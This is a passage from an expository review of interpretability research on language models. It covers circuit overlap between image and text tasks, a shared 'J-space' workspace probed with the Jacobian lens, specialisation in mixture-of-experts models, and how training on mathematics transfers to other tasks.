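In a vision-language model, an image encoder processes the picture first, and a language model then handles the result together with the words of the question. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested whether three such models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) use the same components for a picture as for a text with the same content. They made two versions of five tasks:

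- counting the objects of one kind in a written list or in a picture;
- working out a sum that is typed or that appears in an image;
- naming the colour of, say, the third object from the left in a scene, given a description or a picture of it;
- recalling a fact about a person or landmark, such as the sport an athlete plays, from a name or a photograph;
- deciding whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral from a caption or an image.

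The models usually did better with text. Gemma-3 got 76.1% of the questions about the order of objects right from descriptions but only 46.0% from pictures. (Pixtral was better with pictures on two of the five tasks.)

Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit for each version by scoring attention heads and individual feed-forward neurons with a form of attribution patching. Like Hanna and colleagues, they required each circuit to recover most of the model's normal performance by itself, here more than 80%. The circuits contained between 1% and 20% of the model's components, and those for pictures were usually larger.

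On average, the picture and text circuits for a task shared only 18% of their components. The overlap depended on which part of the prompt the components were processing. The percentages below are adjusted so that 0% is the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes and 100% is a perfect match.

| Part of the prompt | Overlap between circuits | Effect of swapping the components |
|---|---|---|
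| The data (the picture or the text about it) | Close to 0% | Performance falls to the level of random components |
| The question | 12% | Little |
| The last token, where the answer forms | 38% | Little |

The lack of overlap for the data is expected, because patches of an image look nothing like words. The 12% overlap for the question is more surprising, because its words are almost the same in both versions. If neurons divide according to tokens, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest, we would expect much more overlap there.

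Some of the mismatch may be noise. Nikankin and colleagues compared the overlap with chance, but did not report how much two circuits for the same text task overlap when they come from different sets of prompts. If that figure were only 60%, for example, an overlap of 38% would look quite high.

### Different parts, same job

The last column of the table comes from a swapping test. For example, in the circuit for counting words in a list, Nikankin and colleagues kept the components for the list and the answer but replaced those for the question with the ones from the picture circuit. They ran this hybrid on text prompts, ran the opposite hybrid on pictures, and averaged the results.

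The hybrids worked almost as well as the original circuits when the swapped part handled the question or the answer. So either set of components works for those parts, even though the two circuits use mostly different ones. But swapping the components that process the data ruined performance in all five tasks.

This is a real case of what happened in the toy network with two adders, so the low overlap Han and colleagues found between domains doesn't prove that those domains need different kinds of computation.

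The spare components also make ablation results harder to interpret. If either of two sets of neurons can do a job, the model may still do well when one set is disabled, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the model wasn't using that set.

Success in a swapping test is informative because the test can fail. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for grammar and for reasoning could barely do each other's tasks. The comparison is rough, because they swapped whole circuits, while Nikankin and colleagues swapped one part at a time. Still, it suggests that a counting question about a picture and one about a text have far more in common than a grammar task and a reasoning task do, even though the latter two are both text.

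### Pictures become like text too late

If the models handle the question and the answer equally well in the picture and text versions, their trouble with pictures probably starts with how they process the picture itself. Nikankin and colleagues compared the activations for a picture with those for the matching text at each layer. The two became more similar through the network, but slowly. By the layers where the similarity was high, the question tokens had already received most of their information from the picture.

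This suggested a repair that needs no training. The researchers ran the model on a picture and recorded the picture's activations at a later layer. They then ran the model again with those activations inserted into an earlier layer, so that it could use the more text-like version of the picture when processing the question.

Accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing 32% of the gap between pictures and text. Gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on facts to 17.8 points for Pixtral on sentiment. The three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test of questions about images.

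The second run also gives the model extra computation, which might help by itself. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues did the same thing to the text versions, where the activations are already text-like. The gains were smaller in about 79% of the settings they compared. That supports their explanation, but they tried many pairs of layers and reported the best pair for each task, which tends to inflate the gains. For facts, the repair also did worse than the control in more than half of the settings in two of the three models.

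### A hub for meanings

The shift of image representations towards text representations fits the broader semantic hub hypothesis, which Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that a language model uses a shared representation of meaning across languages and media. Nikankin and colleagues describe experiments by Wu and colleagues in which a model's activations for a picture of a cat gradually came to resemble its representation of the word "cat".

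*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example of sharing across languages. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small", and it answered with the Chinese word for "big". Using the Jacobian lens, which links directions in a model's activations to words, they found the English words "big" and "bigger" in the model's middle layers. When they replaced these with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

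So an edit to an English word changed an answer in Chinese. A hub like this is compatible with the separate neurons that Armstrong and colleagues found for each language. Those neurons were mostly in the last layers, where a model would have to turn a shared meaning into words in a particular language.

### What the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues propose that models keep the intermediate steps of reasoning in the J-space. To find its contents at a given layer, they approximate the residual stream $h$ as a sum of a few Jacobian-lens directions:

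$$h \approx \sum_t a_t v_t, \qquad a_t \ge 0$$

Here $v_t$ is the direction for word $t$, and usually no more than 25 of the amounts $a_t$ are above zero. The limit matters because a model's vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has numbers. Without the limit, combinations of these directions could reproduce practically any activation, so the J-space would include everything.

The words in a model's global workspace often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, gives several examples. "ERROR" appears when the model reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out. A protein's function appears when the model reads its raw sequence. When the model works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appear in that order across its layers.

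These readings show that content from very different domains turns up in one format. To find out whether the model uses that content, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one word for another. They measured how much of each of two directions the residual stream contained and exchanged the amounts:

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The columns of $V$ are the two directions, $c$ holds the amount of each, and $\sigma$ swaps those amounts. A residual stream with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything else stays the same.

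They tried this on a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model normally answered 8. After the swap it answered 6, although the prompt names neither animal. Over 50 prompts with an unstated step like this, the swap produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

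The model seems to compute the number from the animal. Swapping the hidden step, the animal, worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "spider" just contains some of the direction for "8".

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the model's activity. Without using the lens, they built a representation of each hidden step by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, then split the representation into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer in 28%. When they swapped the outside part while holding the relevant J-space contents fixed, the answer changed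 in only 6% of trials, so most of the outside part's effect also passed through the J-space.

### One "France" for several questions

A shared representation should work for more than one question. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts about France's capital, language and continent, then made the same swap in each, from "France" to "China". The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic adds that the answer about currency changed to the yuan, and argues that a single edit would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

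Results were more mixed in the larger test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), or 101 (53%) at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were most common where the lens had detected little of the original word before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a similar space in directions the lens can't detect.

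All sixteen questions asked for something like a fact about a word in the prompt, so they show only that one representation can serve several questions, not several domains. The evidence for images is weaker still. The lens can detect that a picture contains a face, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. Murphy and Brostow's experiments provide some of the missing evidence, since adding a word's direction to Qwen3-VL changed the object it named in a photograph.

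### What a model can do without it

Removing the J-space leaves some of the model's abilities intact, so it isn't a general channel for everything. Changing its contents also affects only some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish. The results were much the same for all eight passages.

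Line length gave a cleaner example. To continue a text with regular line breaks, a model has to keep track of the number of characters in each line. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed an answer from 46 to 65. The model can evidently bring information into the J-space when a task calls for it.

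For a broader test, they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, over a range of layers, and ran fourteen tasks. To avoid simply gagging the model, they left in any word that it was likely to produce next. Some abilities hardly changed:

- multiple-choice questions on general knowledge;
- finding the odd one out;
- picking an answer out of a passage;
- judging sentiment;
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

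Performance on other tasks fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, including summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions. Accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero when the removal covered the widest range of layers. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working, probably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

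Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. The tasks also divide by how the model answers. In every task it could still do, the model could choose its answer from a few options or from the text in front of it, whereas in those where its scores fell most, it had to produce the answer itself. Trivia questions and multiple-choice questions both test knowledge, yet only the trivia scores collapsed. Since the lens selects directions for their effect on which words the model says, damage to word production wouldn't be surprising.

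This can't be the full explanation, because writing out mathematical working also requires the model to produce text, and its performance there held up fairly well. So did its predictions for most words in ordinary documents. But the list of tasks supports the automatic–flexible division less clearly than the Spanish and line-length experiments do. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

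On either reading, the division is not by subject, because the model still handles sentiment and general knowledge in one form but would probably fail at them in another. The J-space therefore looks like a second kind of organisation, alongside the specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found for each domain.

### Is it one workspace?

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. The theory describes the brain as a set of specialised processors that work separately, plus a shared channel with limited capacity. Whatever enters the channel becomes available to all the processors. A neural network organised this way would be both general and modular.

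Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, were impressed but had several objections. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, and they list four differences from the brain:

- **Entry.** In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, a process they call ignition. They did not think that the first draft of the study had shown this.
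- **Capacity.** Human working memory has room for about three or four items, while the J-space seems to hold about 25.
- **Units.** The theory predicts special neurons with long connections. The J-space consists of directions spread over ordinary components, which also carry everything else.
- **Loops.** The brain keeps information in the workspace by circulating it. A transformer passes information through its layers once per token.

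Gurnee and colleagues ran further experiments in response to the first two. They blended the input for two countries in varying proportions. Early layers reflected the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activations switched sharply to one country or the other. They also had the model read long lists of unrelated words, and only about six of the words were in the J-space at any moment, with one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list was in the J-space after the model had read a few words, including animals it hadn't read yet. The 25 directions therefore seem to amount to a few ideas, each spread over many related words. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this shows limited capacity, but think it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of people.

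A different objection matters more for generality. In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness point out that the J-space might contain separate groups of representations. A model could have some accessible representations useful for arithmetic and others useful for creative writing, with little influence on each other. The lens would still find both groups, because it picks out any direction that makes a word more likely. The researchers offer this as an illustration and don't consider it especially realistic, but the experiments so far haven't ruled out something like it.

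The other half of the theory, that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules, is also untested. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence for it. Han and colleagues' groups of neurons can't yet be counted as such modules, because nobody has shown that they are encapsulated.

The lens can only find concepts named by a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists words without their relations, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all be present with no sign of how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what determines whether information gets into the J-space.

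Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B in the commentaries. The results across languages replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, which Nanda thinks could be due to a weaker model or mistakes in the replication. For questions with a hidden step, swapping the hidden step had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may therefore simply be related in Qwen, with no real second step taking place. Nanda is still convinced by the main claim, that models store intermediate results in some kind of shared space.

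### Shared directions, separate neurons

Nanda also gives a reason to expect such a space. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" straight away, before it has read the text that determines which ones it will need. Many circuits might use "basketball" later, and many other names might lead to it. It is efficient for all these circuits to use the same direction for "basketball", much as programmers agree on a standard format for passing data between programs. A fact that only one circuit writes and only one other reads doesn't need a common format, so one would expect a mixture of shared and private directions.

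This explains how a model can share representations between domains while using different neurons for each. A neuron for physical reasoning and one for arithmetic can write to the same direction in the residual stream. Attribution patching would then identify different neurons for the two tasks, while the Jacobian lens would show that their outputs share a direction. Interference is less of a problem for a shared direction than for a shared neuron, because training on one task can change which neurons write to the direction without changing how the rest of the model uses it.

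Some attention heads seem to serve the shared space itself. Gurnee and colleagues planted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model to report what it detected. They then disabled the top 1% of heads in the middle layers, ranked by how strongly and accurately they copy J-space directions from one token to another. The model's success rate fell from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads in the same layers did not lower it. In ordinary text, disabling the J-space heads changed the model's most likely next word only 5% of the time, compared with 2% for the random heads.

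These heads may copy whatever the J-space contains, just as the mover heads in GPT-2 Medium copy both names and colours. Butlin and colleagues caution that each head could be copying only part of the vocabulary, because the scores used to find the heads are averages over many words.

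## What happens when modules are built in?

Most of the networks discussed so far run all their neurons on every token, so researchers had to search for specialised groups after training. Engineers can also divide a network into modules before training. Salatiello recommends this because, by the no free lunch theorem, no single design suits every problem. That is a weak reason, since the theorem averages over all possible problems, and nearly all of those are noise. Salatiello also lists practical benefits seen in engineering, where people can replace, add or remove one module without rebuilding the rest. Engineers can test whether modules bring the same benefits to language models.

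### How a mixture of experts routes a token

A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward neurons in a layer with many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Engineers build models this way mainly because the model can have far more weights than it uses on any one token. All tokens usually share the same attention heads.

The router gives each expert $i$ a score $s_i$, a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's residual stream. It turns the scores into probabilities, and the layer adds up the outputs of the top few experts:

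$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} p_i\,E_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and the scores for the token "enzyme" are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which gives probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The first two experts process the token, and the layer adds 0.64 times the first one's output and 0.24 times the second one's to the residual stream. The other two do nothing. (Some models rescale the two weights so that they add up to 1.)

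The token after "enzyme" may go to different experts, and so may "enzyme" itself in the next layer. No step in this procedure assigns experts to subjects. Gradient descent trains the router and the experts together to predict the next token, so an "expert" is just a group of neurons that runs on some tokens and not others.

One part of training even works against subject experts. Routers tend to send everything to a few experts and leave the rest untrained, so engineers add a penalty for uneven use:

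$$L_{\text{balance}} = n\sum_i f_i P_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert. With four experts and one active per token, perfectly even use gives a penalty of 1, while sending every token to the same expert with certainty gives 4. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) points out a problem with computing the penalty over only a few documents at a time: if most of them are about biology, the router has to spread biology across all the experts to keep the load even.

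### What the experts specialise in

In standard models, experts mostly seem to specialise in something narrower than a subject. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used a language model to describe hundreds of experts, based on the 20 passages where each expert's output was largest. One expert in OLMoE, a small open model, closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another continues chemical names after endings such as "-amine". An expert in Qwen3-30B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Some experts did cover something like a subject, including one for patents and legal documents.

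They tested 30 of OLMoE's experts on new sentences written to fit the descriptions. The experts were consistently active on these sentences, and idle in 80% of cases on sentences written for other experts. The 80% figure is unremarkable because OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts per token, which would leave an expert picked at random idle 87.5% of the time. The consistent activity on matching sentences is better evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

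To measure specialisation without descriptions, Herbst, Wermter and Lee sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters of related words, from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones. They then compared each expert's distribution over the clusters, $P$, with the average for its layer, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_c P_c\log_2\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \tfrac12\sum_c Q_c\log_2\frac{Q_c}{M_c}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

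A score of 0 means the expert matches the layer's average, and 1 means the two have no clusters in common. If the layer's tokens split evenly between two clusters, an expert that handles only one of them scores 0.31.

They calculated this separately for the tokens the router sends to an expert (routing specialisation) and the tokens the expert's output makes more likely (functional specialisation). In OLMoE, routing specialisation rose early in the network and again in the middle layers. Functional specialisation rose sharply in the late layers, and was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst, Wermter and Lee conclude that experts in late layers perform narrow tasks rather than covering broad subjects.

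The comparison between 10 and 5,000 clusters is weaker evidence for narrow roles than it looks. Splitting clusters more finely almost always raises a score of this kind, because it can reveal differences within clusters while preserving those between them. Even an expert that specialized in biology as a whole would probably score higher with 5,000 clusters. Still, the size of the gap in late layers does suggest narrow roles, and the individual examples support this.

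Lasy and colleagues dispute that an expert has only one role. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into recognisable features, and for each expert found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would use it. If each expert had one subject, its features should fall into a single cluster of related topics. They fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with about 17 for features picked at random. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated features can share an expert because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere.

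These two accounts may be compatible, because a description based on the 20 passages where an expert is most active could easily miss its other functions.

Some evidence also suggests that routing has little to do with subjects. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue that a router only takes weighted sums, so it must send tokens with similar activations to similar experts. They conclude that any specialisation comes from the model's representations. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that stays the same across domains.

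But domain specialization is easier to find in neurons than in whole experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied six models and listed the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most in each of five domains (chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code). Two lists from the same domain shared 58–74% of their neurons, while lists from different domains shared 15–24%. Random lists would share about 6%. The neurons specific to one domain were spread over experts that also served other domains, although 13–23% of the experts held most of them. The router also sent those experts more tokens from that domain than from others.

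The neurons listed for a task depended on its format as well as its subject. Lists for multiple-choice questions and for written answers on the same kind of material shared only 35% of their neurons, while two lists in the same format shared 61–67%. This makes it more likely that question format explains some of the overlap that Han and colleagues found among physical reasoning tasks.

### One pool of experts per document

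Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained a mixture of experts to form groups that work on their own. They did not label any text by subject. Instead, they relied on the fact that a document usually has one subject, and made all of its tokens draw on the same pool of experts:

1. Average the router's probabilities over every token in the document.
2. Keep the experts with the highest averages as the document's pool.
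3. Send each token to its top experts within the pool.

Suppose a layer has three experts and a document has two tokens. The router's probabilities are 60%, 5% and 35% for the first token and 10%, 50% and 40% for the second, so the averages are 35%, 27.5% and 37.5%. A pool of two contains the first and third experts, which have the highest averages. Without the pool, the second token would go to the second expert, but with it the token goes to the third.

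The pool size varied at random from document to document. In a smaller trial with a fixed pool of 32 experts, the model did worse with all its experts switched on than with 32 of them. The balance penalty also had to be calculated over many documents at once, since a penalty calculated over a few would push each document's tokens toward different experts again.

EMO has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, eight of which are active for any token. EMO trained on a trillion tokens of text, then on 50 billion more at a falling learning rate. For comparison, Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a standard mixture-of-experts model of the same design on the same data.

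They describe the two models as equal when all the experts are available, but EMO is probably slightly worse. It scored 42.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, against the other model's 42.4%, but was 0.8 to 1.9 points behind on the other four sets of tests. When they trained both on only 130 billion tokens, EMO was again ahead on MMLU and behind on the other four.

The difference appeared when they deleted experts. For each subject group in MMLU, they used between 103 and 1,427 questions to find the most relevant experts, removed the others and tested the model on different questions. The standard model lost about 10 points with a quarter of its experts left and 15 with an eighth, while EMO lost about 1 and 3. The table also includes a standard model that followed the pool rule only for the last 50 billion tokens. All scores are percentages.

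| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | Rule added late, MMLU | EMO, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 42.3 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 6.9 |

Even a late change to the rule made the model much easier to divide. But these models are weak, and a mathematics score of 12% has little room to fall, so the last column provides little evidence about whether mathematical reasoning can run on a fraction of a capable network.

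The small groups also did badly on miscellaneous questions. On MMLU's "other" category, which Wang, Bhagia and Min left out of the averages above, 32 experts from EMO did worse than a 32-expert model trained from scratch, as you would expect if each group lacks knowledge stored in the others.

To see what the groups had learned, the researchers clustered tokens by the experts the router favoured. In the standard model, the clusters corresponded to kinds of word, such as prepositions or definite articles. In EMO, they corresponded to topics, such as health, US politics and film reviews. The rule guarantees that the tokens of one document share experts, but EMO learned without instruction to use the same pool for different documents on the same topic.

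Wang, Bhagia and Min ran a first test of Salatiello's idea of replacing one part at a time. They took 32 experts out of EMO, trained them further and put them back. The whole model improved, but it did not perform as well as the 32 experts did on their own.

### Experts modelled on the brain

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, chose the division themselves. They copied every layer of a trained language model four times, including its attention heads, and assigned the copies to language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Each expert corresponds to a network in the human brain, and each token goes through one expert per layer. Training had three stages:

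1. They collected 3,055 worked answers to problems in logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, and had GPT-4o label each sentence with one of the four experts. Each expert then trained on the sentences with its label.
2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same answers.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples, without labels.

The division persisted through the third stage, although nothing in that stage enforced it. The router sent most tokens to the language expert in the early layers and to an expert that suited the task in later layers, such as the logic expert for mathematics.

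When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the logic expert, mathematics scores fell substantially, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. The effects on some broader tests were less clear-cut. For example, removing the world expert also lowered scores on social tasks in one test of reasoning.

Removing the language expert usually reduced scores to about the level of guessing, whereas Han and colleagues disabled the language neurons of an ordinary model with little effect on its reasoning. The results are compatible because the language expert here is a full copy of each layer and handles nearly every token early on, so removing it disrupts much more than grammar.

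AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their model with an undivided one and with a four-expert model that lacked the brain-like assignment. These are average scores, in %, over eight tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning:

| Starting model | Undivided | Four experts, no assigned roles | Four experts, brain-like roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 31.6 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 38.5 | 39.0 | 38.7 |
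| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.5 | 38.8 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.4 | 51.1 | 52.2 |

In the two Llama models, giving the experts brain-like roles recovered about half of the performance lost by dividing the models. But how they compare with undivided models depends on the choice of tests. On six tests that AlKhamissi and colleagues picked to suit the experts' domains, the brain-like version of Llama-3.2-1B averaged 36.3%, slightly ahead of the undivided model's 35.8%.

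### Does modularity help?

Mixtures of experts work better than undivided models that do the same amount of computation per token. After 130 billion tokens, the standard mixture in the EMO experiment scored 37.5% on MMLU, while an undivided model with as many active parameters scored 33.0%. But the mixture had about 14 times as many weights in total, and its experts did not specialize by subject. The gain is therefore evidence for using weights selectively, not for subject modules.

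Dividing the work by subject seems to make little difference to accuracy. It lowered EMO's scores by a point or two on most tests, and the brain-like models were within about 1.5 points of the undivided ones on average. The brain-like models also stored four copies of every layer, which gave them much more room for knowledge but did not raise their scores. Subject modules do offer convenience, since someone who only needs a model for medicine can run a small part of EMO in much less memory. Both experiments used small models, and the effect on accuracy could be different in large ones.

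Neither experiment can show how a network would organise itself without built-in modules. The ablations of the brain-like model show that its training worked, because performance on mathematics depends on the expert trained on logic. Different labels might have produced a different but equally stable division. AlKhamissi and colleagues group physics problems with logic, and everyday physical common sense with knowledge of the world, whereas Han and colleagues treat physical reasoning as a separate domain. Both schemes are based on the human brain, and successfully training a model with one is not evidence against the other.

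The same labels also failed to produce the intended division in one model when the design changed. AlKhamissi and colleagues copied only the feed-forward part of each layer and left the attention heads shared, as most mixtures of experts do. The 1-billion-parameter Llama still specialised, but the 3-billion-parameter one did not.

EMO comes closer to a fair test because it has a comparison model that differs only in the training rule. That model sorted tokens by kind of word, although sorting them by topic would have given nearly the same accuracy. Gradient descent can evidently reach either arrangement, much as it could have given the toy network one adder or two. But the comparison model was also trained with a penalty for using its modules unevenly. Ordinary undivided networks have no such penalty, so they remain the better place to look for divisions that arise without help.

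## Does training in one domain improve performance in others?

Two tasks can use the same part of a network without training on one improving performance on the other, as with the toy network's adder. Researchers who measure transfer in real models mostly train them on mathematics, because a program can easily check the answers.

### Imitating solutions or rewarding answers

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared over 20 models that do well in mathematics. They tested the models on mathematics, other reasoning tasks (such as science, programming and planning) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions. All nine supervised fine-tuning (SFT) models with reported transfer results got worse overall at the tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six reinforcement learning (RL) models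 got better.

This comparison isn't quite fair to SFT. Seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that had already learned to follow instructions, so they had more abilities to lose. All six RL models started from base models, which have only had pretraining.

Huan and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which they trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems in both ways. For SFT, a larger model wrote solutions, and the researchers kept those with the right final answer for the smaller model to imitate. For RL, the reward depended on whether the final answer was right. These are the scores, in %:

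| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Easier competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
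| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as the RL model's average on the four tests from GPQA to HeadQA, but the scores average 51.0.)

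RL raised every score, although all the training problems were mathematical. SFT did nearly as well on most of the mathematics but lowered the scores for programming, medicine and everything in the last four rows.

Some of this damage reflects how the model answers more than a loss of knowledge. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% must be failing to give a usable answer to almost every question. In an example of this kind of failure, Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets and told the model to repeat the request before answering. The SFT model produced thousands of tokens about the instructions and never wrote the email. The RL model repeated the request and wrote a polite resignation, but left out the brackets.

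RL also changed the model's choice of words much less than SFT did. In the RL model's answer to the email request, 14 tokens ranked differently from where the base model would have put them, compared with 158 in the SFT model's answer. This makes sense because RL trains a model on answers it was already fairly likely to write, while SFT trains it on answers from another source. But Huan and colleagues also used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, so some of the extra change may come from larger updates.

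### The transferability index

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with a single number. They first calculate the average relative gain for each group $g$ of tests, where $n_g$ is the number of tests in the group:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b}\frac{\text{after}_b - \text{before}_b}{\text{before}_b}$$

The transferability index compares the gain outside mathematics with the gain in mathematics:

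$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{maths}}}$$

An index of 50 means that, in relative terms, scores outside mathematics rose half as much as scores in mathematics. A negative index means that scores outside mathematics fell.

Because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, a small gain there makes the index very large. Huan and colleagues trained another SFT model on shorter solutions, and its mathematics scores rose by only 18% on average, compared with 176% for the RL model. Its scores on other reasoning rose by 134%, slightly less than the RL model's 148%. The index is nevertheless 741.5 for this SFT model and about 80 for the RL model, which would suggest that the SFT model transferred nine times as well, even though it improved less on both.

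The index also measures losses relative to the improvement in mathematics. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the SFT model with shorter solutions lost 45% on average and has an index of −250. The SFT model with longer solutions lost 65%, but its index is only −41 because it improved more in mathematics.

A low starting score can distort the index too. The 134% gain comes entirely from ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. On the other three reasoning tests the same model lost 4% on average, so without ACPBench its index would be about −25. The starting score of 10.7% is also suspicious, because it is lower than one would expect from guessing on a multiple-choice test. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same base model on ACPBench. Much of the apparent gain in planning probably came from the model learning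 to give its answer in a form the test could recognise.

The individual scores are therefore more informative than the index. Even without ACPBench, they show that the RL model improved at science, programming and medicine.

### The same training, opposite results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave the same RL training in mathematics to two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, using almost the same problems as Huan and colleagues. Both models got better at MATH500. On 14 tests outside mathematics, the two moved in opposite directions on eight. The largest differences (scores in %) were:

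| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Science questions (Science) | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen had not, which may explain part of the contrast, since Qwen could still gain from learning how to answer a question. But this can't explain all of it, because Qwen also gained 13.5 points on MC-TACO, where it didn't have to write an answer. The researchers scored that test from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

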